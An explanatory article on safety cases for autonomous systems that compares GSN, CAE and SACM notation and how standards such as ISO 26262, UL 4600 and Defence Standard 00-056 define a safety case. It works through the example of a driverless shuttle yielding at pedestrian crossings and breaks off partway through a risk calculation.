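# Safety cases for autonomous systems: what claims, arguments and evidence mean, and why the definitions matter

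## What a safety case is and what its parts are called

A safety case is a reasoned explanation, backed by evidence, of why a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. The nuclear, defence, aviation and railway industries have long written safety cases for their regulators to review, as Wei, Kelly and colleagues note in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019). Companies that build driverless vehicles now write them too. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for the same kind of document about any property, such as security or reliability. Standards bodies word the definition of a safety case differently, but they agree on its core parts, which are a claim about the system, an argument that gives reasons for the claim, and evidence, such as test results, analyses or records, that supports those reasons.

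### Piper Alpha and goal-setting rules

On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, a large oil production platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, reported in 1990. It made 106 recommendations, according to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*, and the government accepted them all.

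British offshore law had mostly prescribed particular measures. Cullen wanted new regulations that would mainly "set goals to be achieved rather than prescribe specific measures", according to the summary of his report that the government gave the House of Commons (Hansard, 1990). Suppose a prescriptive rule required a fire pump of a certain capacity on every platform. The operator would fit the pump and an inspector would check it, but neither would have to explain why it was enough for that platform. Whoever drafted the rule would have decided that, perhaps years earlier and with other platforms in mind. A goal-setting rule would instead require the operator to keep the risk from fire acceptably low. The operator would then choose the measures and have to explain in the safety case why they suffice.

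The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) describes how operators had to submit a safety case for each installation, and have it accepted, before operations began. Operators finished putting the regime in place in November 1995, more than seven years after the disaster.

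The idea was older than the disaster. Cullen's report examined comparable rules for onshore plants, the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations of 1984. Allison (1995), then head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, began his account of the change with the Robens committee on workplace safety, which the government set up in 1970, though he still called the new offshore regime a "radical shift". An operator with an accepted safety case still had to obey other rules, some of them prescriptive. Cullen expected that some detailed rules would have to stay, and by March 1996 the government had made four sets of new offshore regulations, including one on the design and construction of installations and wells (Hansard, 1996).

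This history matters for autonomous systems because prescriptive rules work best where regulators already know which measures are effective, and for a new kind of machine they often don't. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems at the London safety consultancy Adelard, see a growing trend in novel technologies towards high-level objectives that leave open how a developer shows it has met them. Somebody then has to explain in writing how the objectives were met, and it helps if writer and reader agree on what the parts of that explanation are called.

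### The parts, tried out on a shuttle

In a driverless vehicle, the automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, such as roads, speeds and weather. A robotaxi's ODD may cover most of a city, while a simpler vehicle's may be a single street.

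Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital. The shuttle follows one fixed route, never exceeds 20 kilometres an hour, and runs only in daylight when there is no snow or ice. Those limits are its operational design domain (ODD). The route has six marked pedestrian crossings, where the shuttle must yield to people on foot.

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that can be true or false. "Yield to pedestrians" is not a claim because it is an instruction. The top claim is the one that everything else in the safety case is meant to support. Here, the top claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at marked crossings on its route. Unreasonable risk is risk judged unacceptable in a given setting by society's standards, a definition that leaves much to be decided.

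Nobody can test the top claim directly, so the developer puts two narrower claims under it. One is that the shuttle detects any pedestrian on or waiting at a crossing from at least 15 metres away. The other is that, once it has detected a pedestrian, it stops within 10 metres.

The argument is the reasoning that shows why those lower claims support the top one. To yield, the shuttle has to notice the pedestrian and stop before reaching them, and 15 metres of warning is more than the 10 metres it needs to stop. The figures are at least plausible. At 20 kilometres an hour, the shuttle covers about 5.6 metres a second. If its computers take half a second to react, it travels 2.8 metres before the brakes act, then another 6.2 metres at a steady deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, for a total of 9 metres.

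Evidence is information used to support a particular claim, and the shuttle's developer has two pieces of it. The first is a report on detection tests, in which engineers drove the shuttle towards dummy pedestrians on a test track and logged the distance at which it first detected them. The second is a report on braking trials on wet and dry surfaces, with the stopping distance measured from the moment of detection. Each report supports one of the lower claims. Neither addresses unreasonable risk, so the argument has to connect the lower claims to the claim about that risk.

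Context and assumptions are easy to confuse. Context is the stated conditions under which a claim is meant to hold, including the ODD. An assumption is a claim taken as true without support inside the case, for example that no parked vehicle hides people waiting at a crossing. Snow is outside the shuttle's ODD, so the case doesn't cover journeys in snow. If a parked delivery van hides people waiting at a crossing, the assumption is false, and the case's conclusion may be wrong even though the case covers that journey.

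### Toulmin's model

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he objected that formal logic was a poor account of how people justify claims in practice, and took the law court as a better guide. His model separates the claim from the grounds, the facts someone offers for it, and from the warrant, the reason those facts bear on the claim. A qualifier states how strongly the claim holds ("presumably", "in most cases"), and a rebuttal states the circumstances in which it would fail.

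For the shuttle, the grounds are that it detects pedestrians from 15 metres and stops within 10. The claim is that it will yield to them. The warrant is that a vehicle can yield to anyone it detects from beyond its stopping distance. A careful author would add the qualifier "almost always" and the rebuttal "unless someone steps out from behind a van when the shuttle is five metres away".

Separating grounds from warrant is useful because objections to each need different answers. More trials would answer a critic who thinks the braking trials were sloppy, but not one who accepts every measurement and still doubts that stopping distance determines whether pedestrians get hurt.

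Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the more widely used of two diagram notations for safety cases, was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), Toulmin's work and goal-based methods for writing software requirements heavily influenced GSN's early development. The requirements methods are probably why a claim in GSN is called a goal.

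GSN kept Toulmin's claims and grounds but replaced the warrant with two optional elements: a strategy, which describes the reasoning step, and a justification, which gives a rationale for it. The core notation has no qualifier such as "presumably", so drawing two goals under a third means that the truth of the lower two is sufficient to establish the upper one. GSN also had no element for rebuttals for a long time, and Wei and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it still lacked a specific means of expressing counter-arguments. The 2021 standard added one, along with a way to attach a separate argument about confidence to a link in the diagram.

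Adelard developed the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, which resembles Toulmin's model most closely in its treatment of the warrant. Bloomfield and colleagues attach a side claim to a reasoning step to justify how the lower claims or the evidence support the claim above. A side claim is a warrant written out as a claim, so it can be false and needs support of its own. For Toulmin's rebuttal they use defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. They borrow this concept from informal logic.

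### Matching the terms

The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets standards for the computer industry, publishes a third vocabulary, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), which is mainly for software tools. A metamodel here specifies the kinds of element a case may contain and how they may connect, so that a case drawn in one tool will open in another. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, of October 2023, as the current formal version, with a beta of version 2.4 dated September 2026. People behind GSN and CAE helped write SACM, and it is a convenient common reference for both.

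The GSN column below follows SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* and the mapping by Wei and colleagues. The CAE column is less certain because CAE had no official metamodel and Wei and colleagues built their own. Their metamodel has no side claims, so the side claim entry comes from Bloomfield and colleagues.

| In plain words | GSN | CAE | SACM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Goal | Claim | Claim |
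| Description of a reasoning step | Strategy (optional) | Argument | ArgumentReasoning |
| Item of evidence | Solution | Evidence | ArtifactReference |
| Context | Context | No separate element | Claim marked "axiomatic", or ArtifactReference |
| Assumption | Assumption | Assumption | Claim marked "assumed" |
| Rationale for a claim or step | Justification | Side claim is the nearest | Claim marked "axiomatic" |
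| Link between claims | SupportedBy | IsSubClaimOf | AssertedInference |
| Link between evidence and claim | SupportedBy | IsEvidenceFor | AssertedEvidence |
| Link to context | InContextOf | No separate element | AssertedContext |

Several terms in the table are misleading, and "goal" misleads newcomers most often. In everyday English a goal is an aim, such as "minimise the risk to pedestrians". In GSN that would be an error, because SCSC requires every goal to be a proposition, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures". "Solution" is also misleading, because it is a reference to an item of evidence and doesn't solve anything. Authors must phrase it as a noun ("Fault Tree for Hazard H1") because it makes no claim.

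"Argument" has a broader meaning in some columns than in others. For SCSC, an argument is a whole connected series of claims, and OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022) uses the word in much the same way. In CAE, it is also the name of a single box. An engineer trained in GSN who is asked for the shuttle's argument may hand over the entire diagram, while one trained in CAE may point to one node.

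The elements in the row for reasoning steps differ in whether a diagram can do without them. A GSN author may leave out the strategy. According to SCSC, this removes an explanation for the reader but doesn't change the assertion that the lower goals suffice for the upper one. SACM makes this explicit by treating ArgumentReasoning as a note attached to a link, whereas a strategy in GSN and an argument in CAE are boxes with arrows running in and out. Wei and colleagues found this difference to be the one awkward point in converting GSN to SACM. Their program has to find the goal above the strategy and the goals below it, link them directly, and attach the strategy's text to that link.

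When context is converted, it becomes either a claim or a reference to a document. For example, in SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), a statement about which contractors are working on the project becomes a claim, and a pointer to a system design description becomes a reference.

Converting justifications is more troubling. A GSN justification is only a rationale, such as that an industry standard permits the approach. SCSC's conversion turns it into a claim marked "axiomatic", which OMG defines as true without further argument. A reviewer may well think the standard doesn't fit driverless shuttles, but the converted file marks that point as needing no further argument.

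Even the definition of evidence varies somewhat. Bloomfield and colleagues call evidence factual. OMG describes it as "objective artifacts" in its glossary, but elsewhere in the same specification allows it to rest on expert judgment.

Using these terms does not guarantee a good safety case, and some real safety cases have failed badly. The ISO/IEC standard on assurance cases sets requirements for the existence and structure of a case's contents, but expressly sets none for their quality. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

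### The shuttle case in both notations

In GSN the shuttle case has eight elements. Indentation here stands for the lines of the diagram.

- Goal G1: The shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at marked crossings on its route.
  - Context C1: Shuttle ODD specification
  - Assumption A1: No parked vehicle hides people who are waiting at a crossing.
  - Strategy S1: Argument over the two steps of yielding, detection and stopping
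    - Goal G2: The shuttle detects any pedestrian on or waiting at a crossing from at least 15 metres away.
      - Solution Sn1: Report on detection tests
    - Goal G3: The shuttle halts within 10 metres of travel after detecting a pedestrian.
      - Solution Sn2: Report on braking trials

The goals are drawn as rectangles, the strategy as a parallelogram and the solutions as circles. Lines with solid arrowheads run down from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and from each of those goals to its solution. Lines with hollow arrowheads run from G1 to the context and the assumption, which apply to everything below G1 without being repeated. The standard does not allow an author to attach the two reports directly to the strategy, though Wei and colleagues report that some developers do this. The rule is useful because, without G3, a reader would see a braking report under a heading about yielding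 and would have to guess what it was meant to show.

CAE gives much the same tree, with one addition. CAE has no context box, so the top claim states the ODD.

- Claim C1: Within its ODD, the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at marked crossings on its route.
  - Argument A1: Yielding consists of detection and stopping.
    - Side claim SC1: If the shuttle detects pedestrians from at least 15 metres and halts within 10, it poses them no unreasonable risk at these crossings.
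    - Assumption C2: No parked vehicle hides people who are waiting at a crossing.
    - Claim C3: The shuttle detects any pedestrian on or waiting at a crossing from at least 15 metres away.
      - Evidence E1: Report on detection tests
    - Claim C4: The shuttle halts within 10 metres of travel after detecting a pedestrian.
      - Evidence E2: Report on braking trials

Written out like this, SC1 looks like the weakest statement in the case. If the shuttle stopped perfectly for an elderly man and then moved off while he was still halfway across, he would be in danger even though both test reports would still be valid and C3 and C4 would still be true. The GSN version has the same gap. Its arrows assert that G2 and G3 are sufficient for G1, but no box in the diagram states that assertion, which is the one a reviewer would want to challenge. In SACM, the link between the claims is itself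 an assertion, and an author can mark it as needing support.

CAE's advantage here depends on authors writing down the side claim. Bloomfield and colleagues say they often omit side claims from an outline for brevity, but that a real application would have to state and justify them.

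## How safety standards define the safety case differently

The shuttle diagram has claims, reasoning and references to evidence, but whether it is a safety case depends on the standard the town applies. Under some definitions the diagram alone would nearly qualify, while under others it would need the test reports attached. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, a developer could finish the safety case without reaching the top claim.

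### The definitions

In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998), Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard gave an early and much-copied definition of a safety case as a "documented body of evidence" that provides "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is "adequately safe" for a given application in a given environment. Adelard also drafted safety case requirements for British defence standards, and the current issue of the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), still has a similar definition. It puts the argument before the evidence, defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The reasoning must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and must show that the system is safe for one particular application "in a given environment".

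UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products now in its third edition (2023), uses the ministry's definition almost word for word.

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defines a safety case as an argument that an item's safety requirements are "complete and satisfied by evidence" from development, as quoted in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023). An item is a system or combination of systems that provides a vehicle function. In the current edition, from 2018, the argument must instead show that functional safety is achieved, which means that malfunctioning electronics pose no unreasonable risk. ISO marked this edition for revision in July 2024.

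ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (2022) defines "assurance case", a wider term than "safety case". *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition, which calls for an "auditable artifact" whose argument for a claim is "convincing and sound" and rests on tangible evidence.

| Source | What the case is | What it concludes | Words for its quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
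| Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) | Documented body of evidence | The system is adequately safe | Convincing, valid |
| Defence Standard 00-056 (2023) | Argument supported by evidence | The system is safe | Compelling, comprehensible, valid |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Argument supported by evidence | The system is safe | Compelling, comprehensible, valid |
| ISO 26262 (2011) | Argument | Safety requirements are complete and satisfied | None |
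| ISO 26262 (2018) | Argument | Functional safety is achieved | None |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (2022) | Auditable artifact | Whatever its claim states | Convincing, sound |

Some newer documents for road vehicles don't fit the table. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera can't see well enough in fog. It doesn't define a safety case and borrows the vocabulary of ISO 26262, whose definition fits poorly because it is about malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, mainly uses an "assurance argument" for the AI system, which is usually only one part of the vehicle.

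ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), is written specifically for vehicles like the shuttle. Its scope, as reproduced by the British standards body BSI, is guidance for "achieving and demonstrating safety" of automated driving systems (ADS). ISO's 2024 draft had a clause headed "Description of ADS safety case". Judging by this scope, the aim is to demonstrate the safety of the driving system, which puts ISO/TS 5083 closer to UL 4600 than to ISO 26262.

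### Argument, report or archive

The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises the case's arguments and evidence. In a note to contractors, the ministry warns that the safety case itself might not be deliverable. If it later wants another company to support the equipment, the contract must already require delivery of the safety case. A buyer who mistakes the report for the safety case could leave this requirement out.

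The UK Ministry of Defence's own guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), describes the safety case inconsistently. The summary at the top says the case brings together "all project safety information", but the official definition, quoted a few lines further down the same page, says it is an argument. A contractor who took the summary literally would collect the information without arguing that the system is safe.

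Habli and Kelly (2007) criticised this sort of confusion in "Would the Real Safety Case Please Stand Up?". They argued that a case's integrity depends mainly on how good its reasoning is and how far its evidence can be trusted, and that the report may present that reasoning in various ways. This seems right, and it affects what reviewers do. A reviewer who thinks of the shuttle's case as a document will check that every section is present and signed, while one who thinks of it as an argument will ask whether stopping within 10 metres really protects people at crossings.

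The phrase "auditable artifact" in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is a reasonable compromise. It requires the argument to be recorded but does not specify whether the record is a report, a diagram or a database.

The definitions also differ on when the evidence may arise. In ISO 26262 it comes from development, while the ministry's definition describes the case as "through-life". Suppose the shuttle has run for six months and its operator has logged 40 occasions on which it braked late. That log belongs in the safety case under the defence definition but not under a literal reading of ISO 26262, even though other parts of ISO 26262 cover operation and servicing.

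### Requirements met, or a safe system

The conclusions "the requirements are met" and "the system is safe" differ less than they seem to. The Ministry of Defence also requires contractors to show that they have met every safety requirement and that the set of requirements is complete and consistent. If the set were complete, in the sense that any system meeting all of the requirements would be safe, showing that a system met them all would amount to showing that it was safe.

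Completeness is the hard part, and *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) describes how it fails when engineers divide requirements among components. If every component meets its requirements, the whole system must meet its own. Otherwise the components can all behave as specified while the vehicle does something unsafe. In the paper's example, a vehicle decides to drive past a pedestrian standing very close to the road. It can then no longer stop in time, even though its brakes would pass any brake test, but nobody notices the error unless the pedestrian steps out, perhaps seconds later.

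The shuttle shows what this means for the definitions. Imagine that its developer hands the town a folder with four documents:

- an analysis of what could go wrong if the electronics malfunction, for example if a camera stops sending images or the brake controller drops a command
- a list of safety requirements that answer the analysis, one being that the shuttle starts to brake within 0.3 seconds of losing a camera
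- reports on tests in which engineers unplugged cameras and corrupted commands, all of which the shuttle passed
- a record of an independent review that found no malfunction missing from the analysis

These documents, with a short argument connecting them, can satisfy the wording of either edition of ISO 26262. The requirements are complete for malfunctions, and the tests show that the shuttle meets them, so the developer can conclude that functional safety is achieved.

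The software that recognises pedestrians learned from pictures containing few umbrellas, and in the rain it misses one in 500 waiting people who are holding umbrellas. If 100 such people meet the shuttle at the crossings on a wet day, the shuttle will fail to yield about once every five wet days. This happens even though the cameras work, commands arrive correctly, and the software does what its developers built it to do. The four documents are therefore still accurate, but they don't support the claim that UL 4600 requires, that the shuttle is safe on this route.

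An automotive engineer might object that this criticism is unfair to ISO 26262. The standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), covers hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems, while the umbrella problem falls under ISO 21448. A developer who also applied ISO 21448 would look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, and might well find this one. Cieslik and colleagues accordingly list functional safety goals and ISO 21448 goals separately among the things a safety argument should cover.

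The objection is correct about how the standards divide the work, but someone still has to argue that the two analyses together cover every way the shuttle could hurt a pedestrian. A safety case has to include that argument only if it is defined as showing that the system is safe, rather than just functionally safe.

Defence Standard 00-056 would catch the umbrella problem more directly. It requires contractors to consider the undesired effects of normal functions as well as failures, and to use engineering methods that can detect counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. In a note about autonomous systems, the UK Ministry of Defence tells contractors to analyse unexpected behaviour to find out whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence.

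Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote the original draft of UL 4600, has since proposed a different definition. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025), the safety case shows that safety engineering has ensured that a system meets "a comprehensive set of safety constraints". These are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system, so the proposal partly reflects a dispute about what "safe" means. It returns to defining the case by requirements, but they come from a much wider range of people than the engineers who analyse malfunctions. Showing that the constraints are "comprehensive" is about as hard as showing that the requirements are "complete", as the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 required.

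### "Compelling", "valid" and "sound"

"Compelling" and "convincing" describe an argument's effect on a reader, while "valid" and "sound" are terms from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true.

Requiring an argument to be "valid" in the logician's sense is a weak requirement, because a valid argument can have false premises. If someone had invented the figures in the shuttle's braking report, the argument that uses detection and stopping distance to show that the shuttle yields would still be valid. Requiring a "sound" argument, which must also have true premises, would exclude the invented figures. It would also exclude a case with an honest mistake that nobody could have found, so no reviewer could certify soundness in advance.

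Most engineers probably don't use "valid" and "sound" as logicians do. Loba and colleagues call an argument sound if domain experts judge that its remaining uncertainty "has been sufficiently mitigated". Reviewers can apply that test, but it makes soundness a matter of expert judgment, closer to "convincing" than to the logical sense. The Ministry of Defence's definition uses "valid", and a later clause requires the arguments and evidence to be "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy", but its list of definitions explains none of these terms. Koopman replaced "valid" with "sound" in his proposal and kept "compelling" and "comprehensible".

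Words about the reader have a different weakness because they don't specify who the reader is. A slick case for the shuttle might convince a town council but not an experienced brake engineer. The defence system partly solves this by naming an official, the accountable person, who alone may judge that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The safety case has to support that person's decision.

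ISO 26262 does not use an adjective such as "compelling" in its definition and leaves quality to other procedures, including assessments of whether an item achieves the standard's objectives. This may be more realistic, because an assessor can report which objectives a developer missed but has no measure of how compelling a safety case is.

### Why the wording stays contested

Different groups write the standards for different purposes. A committee on vehicle electronics adapted ISO 26262 from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The Ministry of Defence writes Defence Standard 00-056 for use in contracts, and its main change in 2023 was to replace every "should" in the requirements with "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* has separate entries on practice in medicine, nuclear power, cars, rail, aviation, oil and gas, and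 defence.

Usage varies even within a single ministry. British military aviation has one safety case for each air system. A contractor's contribution to it is called a "safety assessment", although elsewhere in defence that contribution would be called a safety case.

The difference between failures and inadequate design has also affected how standards define the safety case. For conventional electronics, such as a brake controller, engineers could usually specify what the device should do, and the danger was that it would stop doing it. For a driverless vehicle, it is often harder to specify what the vehicle should recognise and how it should respond. ISO addressed this problem in a separate standard, ISO 21448, published as a provisional specification in 2019 and in full in 2022. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it left car makers with two bodies of analysis and a definition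 of the safety case that fits only one of them.

Loosely drafted definitions can also mislead. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, demonstrates this in *Principles of Conceptual Analysis for Electrotechnical Terminology*, a paper in the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal (2024). The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary defines "electric" to cover anything "containing, producing, arising from, or actuated by electricity". Ladkin's gas boiler doesn't work without electricity, so by this definition he has electric heating. Petrol cars are electric cars too, because they need electricity to start. An engineer learning the English terms from this vocabulary would be misled.

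Ladkin's remedy is conceptual analysis. He proposes a new definition: something is electric if electricity is the main source of power for its function. He then examines "power", "source", "main" and "function" in turn to see what each contributes and whether its meaning is clear enough to rely on.

The defence definition of a safety case depends on terms including "argument", "evidence", "compelling", "valid", "safe" and "environment". The ministry's list of definitions has entries for "safe" and "operating environment". It defines "counter-evidence" as a kind of evidence, but has no entry for "evidence" or "argument". It defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", which leaves open what counts as "unacceptable". Conceptual analysis can show a committee that someone still has to decide which levels of harm are unacceptable, but it can't settle that question.

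### Which systems are "AI-based"

A developer also has to work out which standards apply, and for AI that depends on another set of competing definitions. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) compares several of these definitions.

The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. ISO/IEC 22989, a general vocabulary for AI, includes any engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for "human-defined objectives". ISO/IEC TR 24028 describes AI as the capability to "acquire, process and apply knowledge and skills", which Nolte and colleagues criticise for attributing human qualities to a machine and for leaving "skills" undefined. ISO/PAS 8800 has the narrowest definition. It defines an AI system as an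 item or element that uses an AI model, which produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

In the shuttle, a neural network trained on pictures recognises pedestrians, and a few lines of hand-written code apply the brakes when the network detects someone at a crossing. The network counts as AI under any of these definitions. The braking code arguably counts under ISO/IEC 22989 too, because it makes decisions for a human-defined objective, but under ISO/PAS 8800 it contains no AI model. Together, the two make up an AI system under ISO/PAS 8800, because an item needs only one AI model to qualify. So even under this narrower definition, whether the braking code is part of an AI system depends on where the developer draws the boundary of the item.

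Nolte and colleagues think the AI Act's definition would also cover any sufficiently complex rule-based system. This is somewhat overstated, since a recital to the Act excludes systems that only follow rules set entirely by people. Their account of the practical problems is still persuasive. Developers have to extract the relevant demands from overlapping standards, justify each decision not to apply one, and design processes that satisfy several at once. Contradictory definitions can put companies at a disadvantage in tightly regulated markets such as the EU.

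Calling a system AI may not tell anyone much about the danger. Nolte and colleagues argue that many of the problems blamed on AI come from operating in a world that nobody can fully describe in advance. Programmers writing a pedestrian detector by hand could forget people with umbrellas, just as a set of training images could omit them. Only a trained network raises the questions of whether its training images represented the people on the route and how engineers could check it when they can't read its inner workings.

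### Separating the case from its argumentation

Loba and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the inspection company TÜV SÜD, propose a way to settle whether a safety case is an argument or a collection of documents. They note that people often use "safety case" and "safety assurance argumentation" interchangeably. They use "safety assurance argumentation" for the reasoning, drawn as a model in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and "safety case" for that model together with all the documents it refers to for evidence and context.

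In the shuttle's GSN version, the diagram would be the argumentation, and the safety case would be the diagram together with the detection report, the braking report and the ODD specification. The cumbersome term "argumentation" is used because "safety argument" is already a common name for a single branch of such a diagram.

They name the reasoning separately because they consider the established practice of collecting evidence from each stage of development no longer sufficient for releasing an automated vehicle. The separate name makes it obvious when the reasoning is missing. A developer with 3,000 pages of test reports but no diagram would have no safety assurance argumentation, and under this scheme no safety case either.

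The proposal is useful but not quite neutral, because it ties the argumentation to GSN. A company that writes its arguments in CAE or ordinary prose would need to translate them or interpret the definition loosely. The proposal also adds a term to a field that already has many. The paper shows how hard it is to use terms consistently. It carefully separates compliance with law from conformance to voluntary standards, but calls the second branch the "conformance argument" in one part and the "conformity argument" in another.

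### One vocabulary or several

The argument for a shared vocabulary is strongest when one organization writes documents for another to read. A company that makes pedestrian detectors may sell them to a car maker, a shuttle operator and an army. If each customer means something different by "safety case", the company has to write three versions or accept that two customers will misread the one it writes. Loba and colleagues expect common terms to make it easier for developers to communicate with outsiders such as certifiers, who lack the unwritten knowledge developers use to fill gaps. They also point out that automated driving has no standard way to construct a GSN argument.

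However, some differences in wording reflect differences in what people can know. The detector company has never seen the route between the station and the hospital, so it can't conclude that the shuttle is safe there. It can show that its detector meets a list of requirements, so the ISO 26262 approach suits it well. The Ministry of Defence recognises the same problem. A contractor who knows too little about a product's eventual use to assess the risk to life produces an "information set safety summary", which gives whoever assembles or operates the larger system the facts they need. Forcing every supplier to argue that "the system is safe" would produce many unsupported claims.

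Loba and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers derive separate views for certifiers, lawyers and others from a core model of the case. They note that ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 already allows several assurance cases for one system. Industries would lose very little by sharing definitions of "argument", "evidence" and "assumption". They have good reason to differ in what their cases conclude, however, so a first line that states the exact conclusion is more useful than a shared phrase such as "safety case". The detector company's case and the shuttle operator's case can then have the same name without much harm. The danger is that the operator might file the detector company's case as proof that people at the crossings are safe.

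## Claims: what exactly is said to be safe

Stating a safety case's exact conclusion in its first line is hard. For example, the shuttle's top claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at marked crossings on its route. Two honest engineers could read the same test reports and disagree about whether this is true, because nobody has defined how much risk is unreasonable.

### What a testable claim needs

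ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary for the 15026 series of standards on assurance cases, defines a claim as a true-false statement about limits on the values of "an unambiguously defined property". Those limits apply for a certain time and under stated conditions. An author who wants a testable claim therefore has to supply five things:

- a subject, such as a particular vehicle with a particular version of its software
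- a property that somebody can observe, such as how often the vehicle fails to yield
- the conditions under which the claim is meant to hold
- a threshold that separates true from false
- a period during which the claim applies

The definition also includes a limit on uncertainty. A developer might claim 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below the threshold, which is weaker than claiming certainty but usually more honest.

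The threshold need not be a number. For example, the claim "a passenger in any seat can reach an emergency stop button" can be tested with a tape measure or by having someone reach for the button. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the part of the series on structuring a case, notes that some claims concern properties that cannot be measured numerically.

Writers can check a draft claim by asking what result would refute it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous assurance cases, requires evidence to distinguish between a claim and its negation. For example, no test drive could show whether the claim "the shuttle was developed with pedestrians in mind" is true or false.

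Requirements, aims and assumptions can look like claims. "The shuttle shall yield to people at crossings" is a requirement. It expresses a need and remains valid even if the shuttle doesn't yield, whereas the matching claim, "The shuttle yields to people at crossings", would then be false. "To make the walk to the hospital safer" is an aim, a reason for wanting the claim to be true.

An assumption differs from other claims only in that the case offers no support for it, which may be because, as Adelard notes, another party is dealing with it. If the town promises to keep the kerbs clear, the town's own case could support the shuttle developer's assumption about parked vehicles, using parking patrol records as evidence.

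### Rewriting the shuttle's top claim

The original claim already has a subject of sorts and a place. The developer can tighten it one element at a time.

1. **Subject.** A software update can change how the shuttle drives, so "the shuttle" becomes "the shuttle with software release 3.2".
2. **Property.** Pedestrian injuries are what the town cares about, but at six crossings they should be so rare that a year without one would prove little. Failures to yield are easier to count. The developer defines an encounter as one person on or waiting at a crossing when the shuttle arrives, and a failure as the shuttle entering the crossing before that person is across. This also covers moving off while an elderly man is still halfway over, which the original detection and braking tests missed.
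3. **Conditions.** The claim applies at the six marked crossings, within the shuttle's ODD.
4. **Threshold.** The shuttle fails in no more than one encounter in 10,000.
5. **Period.** The claim covers the first 12 months of service.

A specific safety claim might read: "During its first 12 months of service, the shuttle with software release 3.2, operating within its operational design domain, fails to yield in at most one in 10,000 encounters at the six marked crossings." A log of encounters could disprove this claim, but supporting a rate this low before launch would take a great deal of testing.

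The claim can still be true when the shuttle has a known blind spot. Suppose the shuttle has 1,000 encounters a day and runs 300 days a year, 100 of them wet. The threshold then allows 30 failures a year. The umbrella problem (one miss in 500, with 100 such people each wet day) causes 20, so the claim is true if there are no more than 10 other failures. But on wet days, 20 failures in 100,000 encounters is twice the permitted rate. Adding "on wet days and on dry days, counted separately" to the conditions would therefore make the claim false.

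The rewritten claim also no longer mentions unreasonable risk. Somebody still has to explain why one failure in 10,000 is few enough, so the developer should keep the original claim at the top and place the measurable one beneath it. If the measurable claim replaced the original, reviewers could thoroughly check whether the system met the failure rate, but the case would not explain why that rate was acceptable.

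### Risk and expected harm

Most engineering standards define safety by way of risk. In ISO 26262, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk is a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The usual way to combine them is to multiply. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a version for vehicles that adds up the risk from every scenario in the ODD:

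R = Σ (Eᵢ × Pᵢ × Sᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is exposure, or how often scenario i occurs, Pᵢ is the probability of a crash when it does, and Sᵢ is the severity of the crash. Suppose that one in 100 of the shuttle's failures to yield ends in a collision, that each collision injures one person, and that the shuttle fails to yield to one in 100,000 people without umbrellas.

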